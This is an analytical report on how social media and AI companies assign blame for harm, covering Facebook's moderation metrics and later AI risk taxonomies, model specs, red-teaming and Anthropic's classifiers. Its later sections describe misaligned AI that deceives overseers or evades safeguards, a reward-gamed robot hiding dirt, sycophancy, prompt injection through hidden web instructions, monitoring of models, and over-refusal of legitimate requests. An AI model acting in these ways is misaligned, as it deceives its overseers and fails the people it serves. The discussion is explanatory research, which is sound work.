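To estimate prevalence, Facebook takes a random sample of views and has reviewers label the content. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Because the sample includes posts that nobody reported, prevalence counts violations the company missed as well as those it caught. Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) estimated the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook that quarter at 0.08%, or 8 views in every 10,000.

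Prevalence is a good measure of how often people see forbidden content. An outside advisory group found Facebook's metrics reasonable, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Using prevalence also makes the company partly responsible for its recommendation software, since Facebook can lower the number by showing rule-breaking posts to fewer people. But the one-pager presented prevalence as the best measure of how safe the platform is, which it cannot be if permitted content also does harm.

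A teenager might scroll through 200 posts about dieting, all within the rules, and feel worse after each one. Those views count toward total views but not toward views of forbidden posts, so prevalence falls slightly. If everyone spent twice as long looking at permitted posts and saw no more forbidden ones, prevalence would roughly halve, even if people were using the app compulsively. The proactive rate would not change, because the company would not have acted on any of these posts.

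Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The comparison is only partly helpful, because regulators decide which pollutants a factory must measure, while Facebook wrote its own list and could change it. In January 2025 Meta loosened some of its rules, including those on hate speech, and decided to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook then acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in a quarter, the fewest since 2018.

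Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) presented the change as a success, since mistaken removals had halved in the United States while the prevalence of violating content stayed about the same in most categories. The digital rights organisation SMEX objected that the new rules also changed what counted as a violation, so the stable figures probably did not reflect what users were seeing. Meta may well have stopped deleting many harmless posts, but prevalence figures from before and after a rule change do not measure the same thing. Reviewer training can also affect the figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better training and review procedures.

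### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. For years beforehand, soldiers, nationalist monks and others had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya.

In November 2018, Facebook published an assessment of its part in the violence in Myanmar, which it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR. The company agreed that it had not done enough to keep people from using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". In this account, other people did the inciting, and Facebook's fault was policing them too little. Its remedies followed from that view. Facebook hired more reviewers who could read Burmese and banned the army's commander-in-chief. It also removed pages that seemed to be about entertainment and beauty but had links to the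 military, calling them coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

Much of this account is true. The army's pages were deceptive, and Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. More reviewers would surely have caught more incitement.

Amnesty International gave a different account in *The Social Atrocity* (2022). It found that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified content inciting violence and hatred against the Rohingya because they were designed to maximise engagement. On this view, Facebook helped create the audience for the incitement. Amnesty quoted a 2019 internal document in which an employee wrote of "compelling evidence" that features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. It also described a video of Wirathu, a monk notorious for anti-Rohingya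 speeches, that was circulating in 2020 even though Facebook had already banned him. More than 70% of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people after they watched something else.

Meta replied that it supported efforts to hold Myanmar's army accountable for its crimes against the Rohingya. It said that it was using guidance from local civil society groups, the United Nations investigators and the 2018 assessment in its work in the country. In its reply, Meta blamed the army and did not address the charge of amplification.

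Amnesty's evidence makes amplification likely but leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The employee was writing about Facebook in general, and the Wirathu video dates from three years after the massacres. Neither shows how many more people saw anti-Rohingya posts in 2017 because of the algorithms, or how much of the violence would have happened anyway. Still, the two explanations need different fixes. A Burmese-speaking reviewer can delete a post calling for murder, but may have to leave up a dehumanising rumour that doesn't quite break the rules. Changing the recommendation software could limit the spread of both.

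### The 2018 change to the news feed

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" by promoting posts that got people talking to one another. Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' wellbeing. In September 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents, that Facebook had also been worried about a fall in comments and other activity. The new system gave a like one point and a substantial comment 30, and favoured posts that it predicted would score highly.

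Angry posts attract many comments. Facebook's researchers soon found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts, and they warned that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. European political parties told Facebook that they were attacking their opponents more because the new system rewarded it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%.

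These parties used their own names and broke no rule by criticising their opponents, so they were not bad actors in Facebook's sense. Because neither prevalence nor the proactive rate could have shown the shift, the researchers had to learn about it from internal studies and from the parties themselves.

The researchers proposed several fixes, including removing the boost the software gave to posts it predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook did this for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, after tests suggested the change reduced false content. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but did not want to adopt it if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, according to an internal summary of the meeting. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people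 were to comment on or share political posts.

Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and its spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the Journal that any such system would have "some ways that it gets exploited or taken advantage of", and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce them. He was treating a side effect of the company's scoring as the work of people exploiting it, and leaving it to the department that dealt with abuse, although engineers and their managers chose what to reward.

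Later experiments give Stone's reply some support. Academics working with Meta removed reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen American users for three months around the 2020 election. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that those users saw much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources, but their political opinions did not detectably change. Three months may be too short to undo years of influence, and the experiment did not examine how parties choose their messages. The findings make it hard to blame the ranking change for a large part of American polarisation, but the researchers' narrower complaint about what the system rewarded still stands.

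### Scam advertisements

In November and December 2025, Reuters published stories based on internal Meta documents that showed how much the company's own decisions mattered, even in fraud. Fraud should be an easier case for blaming bad actors, because scammers plainly mean harm. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the reporting. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion scam ads a day that showed clear signs of fraud.

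Meta's automated systems flagged many of these advertisers, but the company banned only those the systems rated at least 95% certain to be committing fraud. It charged the others higher prices instead. A lower threshold would shut out more honest businesses, but Meta's limits on lost revenue are harder to defend. In the first half of 2025, managers told the team that vetted questionable advertisers not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. The company's software for personalising advertisements also made people who clicked on one scam likely to see more.

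Meta set up a team to pursue scams and other banned content from Chinese advertisers, and in the second half of 2024 it cut that content's share of Chinese advertising revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team after what a document called a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". By the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

Meta disputed much of this. Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He told Reuters that the China team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had ordered staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. Stone also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and he blamed the surge in scams on "persistent criminals" and organised crime syndicates.

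The criminals are real, and the China team's results show that pursuing them can work. But blaming malicious users may not always lead a company to put more money into stopping them. If the documents are a fair guide, Meta blamed criminals for the problem and still limited what it would spend on stopping them. Concern for revenue explains that limit better than any belief about who was at fault.

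The documents also show that rule-based measures can miss deliberate fraud. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, such as advertisements for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". An estimate of scam prevalence based on those rules would leave out most of these scams. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* noted at the time that no platform publicly reported how prevalent scams were.

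Meta has since reported that it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Ignoring user reports would raise such a percentage. If a company removes 92 advertisements it found itself and 8 that users reported, its proactive rate is 92%. If it also acted on another 100 valid reports, the rate would fall to 46%. There is no evidence that Meta ignored reports for this reason, but in 2023 its staff estimated that the company had dismissed or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports from users about fraudsters messaging them.

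### The trials over addictive design

Since 1996, American law has generally protected websites from liability for what their users post. Families and state governments suing social media companies over harm to children therefore focused on the design of the apps. They argued that certain features kept children using the apps compulsively, which would be harmful even if every post followed the rules.

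In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, on every question about negligence and failure to warn, according to Good Morning America, and the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. The award was $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

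The companies had no malicious user to blame in this case. Their lawyers argued instead that the platforms were safe for most young people, Scientific American reported. Meta called teenage mental health "profoundly complex" and said that nobody could link it to a single app, while Google said that YouTube was a streaming service, not a social media site. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July.

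The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Unlike the Los Angeles case, this one involved malicious users, but the jury still held Meta responsible.

The largest case went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18. The states accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry. Eight days after the trial began, the two sides announced a settlement. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that the settlement covers 51 states and territories and requires changes to Facebook and Instagram. Meta would pay at least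 $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major social media companies agree to comparable protections for young people. When announcing the deal, the California Attorney General said it still needed court approval.

The extra $5 billion accounts for competition. Meta would pay the most if its rivals accepted similar limits, which is also when it would lose the fewest users by protecting children.

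These outcomes do not answer the scientific question, because one jury heard evidence about one woman and companies settle lawsuits for many reasons. Some of Meta's critics also dislike the legal approach. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns people who welcomed the verdicts to consider what they are cheering for. One reason for caution is that design and content are hard to separate. Endless scrolling through dull videos would addict nobody, so a penalty for the scrolling may partly be a penalty for what people posted. Even so, the cases have put a dollar amount on harms that prevalence and the proactive rate do not measure.

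### From social media to AI companies

Some of the people who developed these methods later worked for AI companies. Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's early rules, led trust and safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2023. Ben Nimmo investigated influence operations at Meta and joined OpenAI in 2024 to do similar work. He has recommended François's scheme of actors, behaviour and content to Canadian members of parliament, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

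Nimmo brought at least one method with him to OpenAI, the Breakout Scale, which he had published in 2020. It rates an influence operation by how far the operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. OpenAI used the scale in its May 2024 report on covert operations that had used its models. Like the reports Facebook had published since 2018, OpenAI's report described who was behind each operation, what they did and how large an audience they reached.

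Two careers and one kind of report are weak evidence that AI companies in general took their methods from social media companies. AI companies do not publish figures on where their safety staff used to work, and people who leave a social media company may be trying to avoid its mistakes. AI companies might also have developed similar methods on their own, since any business with millions of anonymous customers soon has to deal with fraudsters, and closing their accounts is an obvious first response.

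## What AI companies say about who causes harm

AI companies publish a great deal about how their products might do harm, and these documents show whom they expect to cause it. In 2019, more than a year before it opened its models to outside developers, OpenAI said it had made a major decision because it feared malicious users.

### GPT-2 and malicious applications

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue many kinds of opening in fluent English. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It instead gave researchers a version that was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review.

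OpenAI feared that people would use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. GPT-2 also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI described these faults as weaknesses for researchers to explore, and discussed them separately from policy. Bias was the one fault it raised in explaining its release strategy, where it worried about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". A model can produce biased language even for a user who means no harm.

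Hardly anyone relied on a language model for facts in 2019, so it was reasonable to treat the underwater fires as a curiosity. The same kind of fault, fluent but false text, became harmful once people started asking chatbots for advice.

In May 2019 OpenAI turned to "staged release", publishing a model about a quarter of the full size and giving two larger ones to partners in AI research and security. Solaiman et al. (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits.

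Nine months after the first announcement, OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI listed five findings from the process, and four of them concerned deception or misuse:

- People who read the full model's text gave it a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The next model down scored 6.72, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full one.
- Researchers on extremism showed that they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism.
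- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone.
- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The fifth finding was that researchers needed standards for studying bias. OpenAI had looked for gender, racial and religious bias in GPT-2 but admitted that its tests were not comprehensive.

The lack of visible misuse is hard to interpret because OpenAI's caution may have worked, or GPT-2 may have been too erratic to be useful to criminals. OpenAI also could not monitor how people used the released versions on their own computers, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

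OpenAI expected the harm to come mainly from bad actors, yet it responded by restricting its own product. It also thought the public would have to become more sceptical of text online, and suggested in a footnote that politicians might consider penalties for misuse.

### Misuse that OpenAI did not expect

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access over the internet to GPT-3, a more powerful successor to GPT-2. The model stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the company could see how people used it and end their access. Eight employees described the results in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022).

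OpenAI prepared for propagandists and hackers by focusing its first rules and detection systems on misleading political content and malicious code. It later stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3. Their purposes ranged much more widely than disinformation, and included advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

The second example stretches the word "misuse" to cover more than deliberate harm. A person who acts out a racist fantasy with a chatbot breaks OpenAI's rules, but may not be trying to harm anyone. When a company reports how much misuse it has stopped, it may therefore be including cases where people broke its rules without meaning harm.

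As an early safeguard, OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could write at once. People in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI expected later operations to use a model to write long texts. It then ran a pilot study of long-form writing and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI employees came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, could be the greater risk.

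This is a small but clear case in which a company's assumption about who would cause harm shaped what it built. OpenAI expected propagandists to use GPT-3 to write long articles, and designed a safeguard against this. To its credit, it checked that assumption and changed its mind. But it replaced one malicious user with another, because it was learning from systems designed to detect people who broke the rules. Those systems would not have detected an honest customer whom GPT-3 had misinformed.

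Other parts of the post are about OpenAI's own failings and the wider effects of its models. The employees admitted that the company had not filtered toxic material from GPT-3's training data as aggressively as it might have, because it had first regarded the model as an internal research project. They complained that existing safety tests often failed to reflect the risks they saw in practice. They also thought that language models might already be affecting jobs significantly, and they described a structural harm, in which fully automated copywriting could benefit the people who use it while damaging "the information ecosystem as a whole".

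OpenAI planned different responses to misuse and to effects on jobs. To help others study misuse, it was looking into publishing statistics on safety incidents. For the effects on jobs, it published a research agenda and asked outside researchers to collaborate. The difference might reflect priorities, but the employees offered another explanation. They found it difficult to classify a single output reliably and even harder to measure the social impact of millions. Banned accounts, for example, are easier to count than lost copywriting work.

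### Two classifications from 2025

By 2025 the leading companies had broader lists of what could go wrong. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* divides failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption.

OpenAI defines human misuse as people applying AI in ways that "violate laws and democratic values". Its examples include scams, censorship, surveillance and personalised propaganda. The definition does not mention the developer's wishes, so if a developer willingly sold a government a system for spying on dissidents, the spying would be misuse under OpenAI's definition but not under Hoffmann's.

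An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour is out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". For example, it might have unintended effects while acting for its user, push people into choices they would not otherwise make, or undermine human control. The definition is broad enough to include many plain errors, such as the miscalculated care hours in Arkansas.

Societal disruption covers growing inequality, social tension and changes in a society's values. OpenAI writes that "AI will bring rapid change" and that societies will have to find democratic ways to decide on the trade-offs. This wording presents the change as happening on its own, although companies choose what to release and when. OpenAI does say it helps by releasing increasingly capable systems step by step, so that society has time to adapt. It now considers its early caution over GPT-2 excessive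 for a system of that power.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has a more detailed scheme. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could seriously harm humanity. By AGI they mean a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They identify four areas of risk:

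- **Misuse:** the user intentionally instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give its overseers a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. One that runs a power grid might overload a line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance.
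- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues sort the areas partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The two companies' categories correspond only roughly:

| Source of the harm | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Adversary, in Google DeepMind's scheme |
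|---|---|---|---|
| A person who uses AI to do harm | Human misuse | Misuse | The user |
| An AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | Misaligned AI | Misalignment | The AI system |
| An AI system that does not know it will do harm | Usually misaligned AI | Mistakes | Nobody |
| Many people, organisations and systems acting on one another | Societal disruption | Structural risks | Nobody |

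Both lists begin with misuse, but they also include problems with the technology itself. Google DeepMind's list goes further than most critics would, since it includes the possibility that an AI system is itself the adversary.

### Sorting harms by adversary

Shah and colleagues chose this arrangement to group harms that call for similar defences. To stop malicious users, they would first test whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, they would monitor its use, restrict access to people the company has vetted, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. They would then look for weaknesses through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm.

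The plan for misalignment starts with training the model well, which requires people, helped by AI, to judge its work accurately. If that fails, the plan is to treat the model like an employee who might betray the company, by limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Monitoring and access control therefore appear in the plans for both misuse and misalignment. Sorting risks by adversary makes this overlap easy to see, and a company that has learned to monitor its users may find it easier to start monitoring its models.

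The scheme is less useful for harms without an adversary. Shah and colleagues exclude both mistakes and structural risks from the paper's scope. They argue that ordinary testing and safety engineering already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work as well for AI. They mention only a few precautions, such as keeping AI away from decisions with extreme stakes. They exclude structural risks largely because a developer has less power over them.

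This choice is defensible in a paper about catastrophes, and Shah and colleagues say that lesser risks matter too. But it would be a bad guide to a company's whole safety budget, because AI failures were the largest group in Hoffmann's sample of incidents, and most of those failures had no adversary.

The developer is also missing from the list of possible adversaries. Google DeepMind defines both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, so neither covers harm that the developer wanted or was willing to accept. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible. The users mean no harm, and the chatbot does what its developer intended. If competition drove the company to do this, the result could be classed as a structural risk, but that would understate the role of the company's own decision. Shah and colleagues acknowledge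 that their four areas are not exhaustive, and Hoffmann's "harm by design" would fill part of the gap.

Some cases move between categories depending on what the AI system knew. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and it calls the plan brilliant because people rated flattering answers highly during its training. He invests and loses his savings. This is misalignment if the chatbot could tell that the plan was poor, and a mistake if it could not. The harm is partly structural if the company knew about the flattery but kept it because customers preferred it to a rival's honest answers. Shah and colleagues would probably call most sycophancy misalignment, because their very broad notion of knowledge includes an "instinctive" bias learned in training.

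### A study of 75 company documents

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, since a few prominent texts could give a misleading impression of how companies talk. They searched each company's website through Google for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took 25 documents from the top results for each company. They finished collecting by July 2025. About half of the documents were updates on topics such as new policies and committees, 28 were opinion pieces, and the other nine gave help or research guidance.

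The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes particular arrangements of power seem natural. Two of them developed a list of themes and tested it on samples of the documents, and one then applied it to all 75. They also looked at how the companies described the people involved and what the companies left out.

They found that the companies spread responsibility widely. Developers promised to test their models, users were supposed to follow the rules and not trust answers too much, and governments were supposed to write sensible regulations. The companies were much vaguer about accountability, which the researchers defined as an obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. In the invented bank fraud, the bank's customers could learn from documents like these who was working to prevent the next fraud, but not who would answer for the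 money they had already lost.

In one document, Google accepted a duty to act when it put companies and developers "at the frontline of defense from bad actors". It was much warier of being held liable when that defense failed, and advised governments to be cautious about changing AI liability law because the wrong rules might "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety".

In one document, OpenAI came closer to bad-actor framing when it wrote that it could not predict all the good ways people would use its technology, "nor all the ways people will abuse it". The sentence covers only what people do with the technology and omits the unpredictable ways it could fail an honest user. But one sentence is weak evidence, and OpenAI also said in the same document that its tools "come with real risks".

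The 75 documents also contain a lot of evidence that companies do not blame only users. Anthropic discussed sycophancy and models that state a desire for power. Google warned about bias, false information and AI systems that might recognise a conflict with human instructions and deliberately get around safeguards. The Google document about bad actors even includes the example of a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet because its maker rewarded it for removing visible dirt quickly. In this example, there is no malicious user, and the fault lies in the objective that the maker chose.

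De and colleagues acknowledge that they read only public documents, so they could not see how the companies work internally, and that another team might interpret the same passages differently. Their sample depends on Google's search rankings and their choice of search terms. They considered Microsoft but excluded it because most of its documents addressed business customers, and they did not examine smaller companies. They describe themes without counting how often each appears, so the study cannot show whether malicious users get more attention than faulty models.

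The finding about accountability is plausible but perhaps unsurprising, because a company is unlikely to offer in a blog post to pay for future harm, whoever it blames. The finding is therefore better evidence about how companies protect themselves in general than about bad-actor framing.

### Rules for the model's own conduct

In 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft both published long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's is a new version of its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier version had a section called "Stay in bounds" on how a model should avoid "facilitating harm or abuse". Facilitating harm means helping someone else cause it, so this section was mainly about refusing requests.

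The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more attention to harm that the model does itself. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version organises its rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. To minimise harm, a model must respect firm safety limits and consider the foreseeable consequences of its own actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

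Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions line by line. The old version listed three sources of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new one lists third-party manipulation, failures originating with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models). Third-party manipulation covers a case that Google DeepMind's scheme leaves out. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an AI assistant obeys them while shopping for someone, the adversary is neither the user nor the AI.

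OpenAI has also merged its two kinds of model failure into one. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, which is reasonable because a model that pursues the wrong goal needs a different repair from one that pursues the right goal clumsily. He welcomed a new section that requires models to support human oversight and report signs of their own misalignment. He was less happy that OpenAI now lets users override the rule about controlling side effects. The practical change may be small, but side effects can harm other people, and a user cannot consent on their behalf.

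Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft forbids models to take certain actions, and Microsoft asked the public for comments, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). People can lose control of a powerful AI system without a malicious user being involved, so Microsoft is plainly worried about more than bad actors.

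These documents are good evidence that both companies take model failure seriously, but they describe intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Microsoft intends its code to guide models from 2027. A rulebook for models also has to address how models behave, whatever its author believes is the main cause of harm, so a company could write excellent rules for its chatbot and still blame the customer when something goes wrong.

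### What companies report regularly

AI companies publish some kinds of documents repeatedly, and these show what a company has arranged to track. The best known is the threat report, in which a company describes malicious users it has found on its own service and what it did about them. OpenAI's May 2024 report on covert influence operations was an early example, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published others since.

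A typical threat report is a collection of cases, each built around a suspect such as a criminal gang or a group with links to a government. This format helps other companies look for the same people and tells the public about actual events. But it leaves out harms that have no culprit, such as a chatbot giving thousands of honest people the same bad tax advice.

The law encourages some of this record-keeping. De and colleagues quote a transparency report that OpenAI published under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets rules for online services. The report covers most of 2024 and contains data on content, users and the people who report them. In it, OpenAI said that its policies would change with "patterns of potential abuse" and other factors.

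Developers report on model failures mainly in system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A company usually publishes one with each major model. System cards mostly describe what testers found before release, whereas threat reports describe what people did afterwards, so the public tends to hear about misuse from real events and about model failure from tests. Companies sometimes publish accounts of a model that misbehaved in use, but usually in response to a particular incident.

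Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) shows that regular reporting can cover more than malicious use. It describes policies for sensitive conversations between people and AI, work with teenagers on healthy use, efforts to make Microsoft's systems more reliable in languages that are rare in training data, and training for older adults who face AI-enabled fraud. Only the fraud training is clearly about malicious people. The summary usefully describes what Microsoft has done about these problems, whereas a threat report describes what went wrong and who was involved.

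AI companies have ordinary reasons to publish more about malicious users than about honest users harmed by a model's mistakes. When a company bans a fraudster, its staff have already collected the evidence and can publish it without embarrassing the company or its customers. A customer who follows bad advice may never complain, and describing that customer's conversations publicly would raise privacy problems and might lead to a lawsuit. Computer security teams also have a long tradition of warning one another about attackers. These reasons apply even if nobody at the company believes that malicious users cause most of the harm. Readers may still get that impression, because they see far more stories about criminals than about harmed customers.

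### How well the documents fit the definition

Bad-actor framing blames harm mainly on ill intent and treats the technology as otherwise sound. None of the major texts discussed here does both. The GPT-2 announcement comes closest, since nearly all the feared harms it describes involve malicious people. But OpenAI also mentioned the model's bias and thought the full version too dangerous to release, so it did not treat the technology as otherwise sound. Individual sentences, such as OpenAI's remark about the ways people will abuse its technology, come closer to this framing when read alone. Threat reports concentrate on malicious users, but this does not imply that other kinds of harm are minor.

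AI companies have written about bias since 2019 and at length about misaligned AI. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, that companies ignore model failures because they think only users are dangerous. It counts less against the version that companies focus mostly on harms with an adversary, whether a fraudster or a scheming AI. Google DeepMind's paper fits that version well, and a company that followed the paper could spend heavily on model failure while neglecting ordinary errors and the effects of competition.

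Planned documents may also be the most balanced statements companies make about who causes harm. Lawyers and policy staff have time to revise them, and no victim is waiting for an answer. A company has a stronger motive to blame a user when a reporter asks about a particular death or fraud, or when a court is deciding who should pay.

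## Filters, monitoring and account bans

A company that expects malicious users to cause harm has to work out who they might be and how its model could help them. In the plan Shah and colleagues set out for Google DeepMind, staff begin by imagining an attacker, and testers try to act like one at the end.

### From an imagined attacker to a safeguard

The first step is threat modelling. Staff write realistic accounts of how someone could do severe harm with an AI model, including who the attacker is, what help they need and how much damage would follow. For example, if staff worry about a gang that breaks into hospital computers and demands a ransom, they would identify the abilities that matter, such as finding weaknesses in software.

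They then test whether the model has those abilities by giving it tasks that need similar skills, without attacking a real hospital. The company also sets a threshold, a score above which this kind of misuse becomes plausible. If the model scores below it, the company can argue that the model needs no safeguards against this attacker. Safeguards take time to build, so Shah and colleagues suggest forecasting when future models will reach the threshold.

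Once a model passes the threshold, the company adds its safeguards. It also has to protect the model from theft, because a thief with a copy could run it without monitoring. One precaution is to limit how many employees can access the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without someone else's approval. Shah and colleagues also propose using AI to strengthen likely targets, for example by quickly fixing weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

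A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. Real attackers may put in far more effort than the testers, so the testers get advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version of them. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. The company uses the results to write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but they admit that researchers do not yet know how to turn this into an estimate of overall risk.

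This process suits its purpose, but the threshold would be a misleading guide to harm in general. A weak model passes easily because it cannot help a hacker or a poisoner, but the same weakness may endanger honest users. A model with too little chemistry knowledge to help a poisoner may also be unable to warn a patient that two medicines are dangerous together.

### Refusal training

After a model has learned from a huge body of text, developers train it to refuse harmful requests. They reward it for declining these and for helping with innocent requests that look similar. The hard cases are "dual-use" requests, which could serve a good or a bad purpose.

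*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that a model can give an unsafe answer to a dual-use request for two reasons. The researchers took requests that a model had answered unsafely and had the model choose between an unrestricted answer, a limited answer and a refusal. A model that chose the unrestricted answer had missed the risk, while one that chose a limited answer or a refusal could recognise the risk but had failed to act on it in its original answer. Models with similar safety rates failed for different reasons, so two companies whose models have the same score may need to train them differently.

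Models also refuse too much. A hospital's security staff need to ask how attacks work to stop them, and a model that refuses to answer makes the hospital slightly less safe. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of cybersecurity tests, therefore counts refusing a legitimate defensive request as a fault, alongside helping too much with a risky one. It also distinguishes analysing a weakness from writing code to demonstrate it and from carrying out an attack. A model that made the same distinctions could explain a weakness to the hospital's staff without producing ready-to-use attack code.

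Shah and colleagues report that removing dangerous knowledge from a model altogether, which researchers call unlearning, "has so far remained elusive technically" and may damage too many beneficial uses. For example, chemists need much of the same knowledge that a poisoner would use.

### A classifier system and its costs

If a model fails to refuse a harmful request, a classifier may still block the response. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains these classifiers on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about these subjects.

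*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the computing needed, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, who work at Anthropic and thought these costs had limited its use. It checked the user's request and the model's answer separately. In January 2026 they published a new version that reads the two together, in two stages:

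1. A very small program called a linear probe examines the model's internal activity as it writes. The model has already done most of the necessary computing, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.
2. A separate classifier, built from one of Anthropic's smaller models, examines the suspicious exchanges. The system combines its score with the probe's and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

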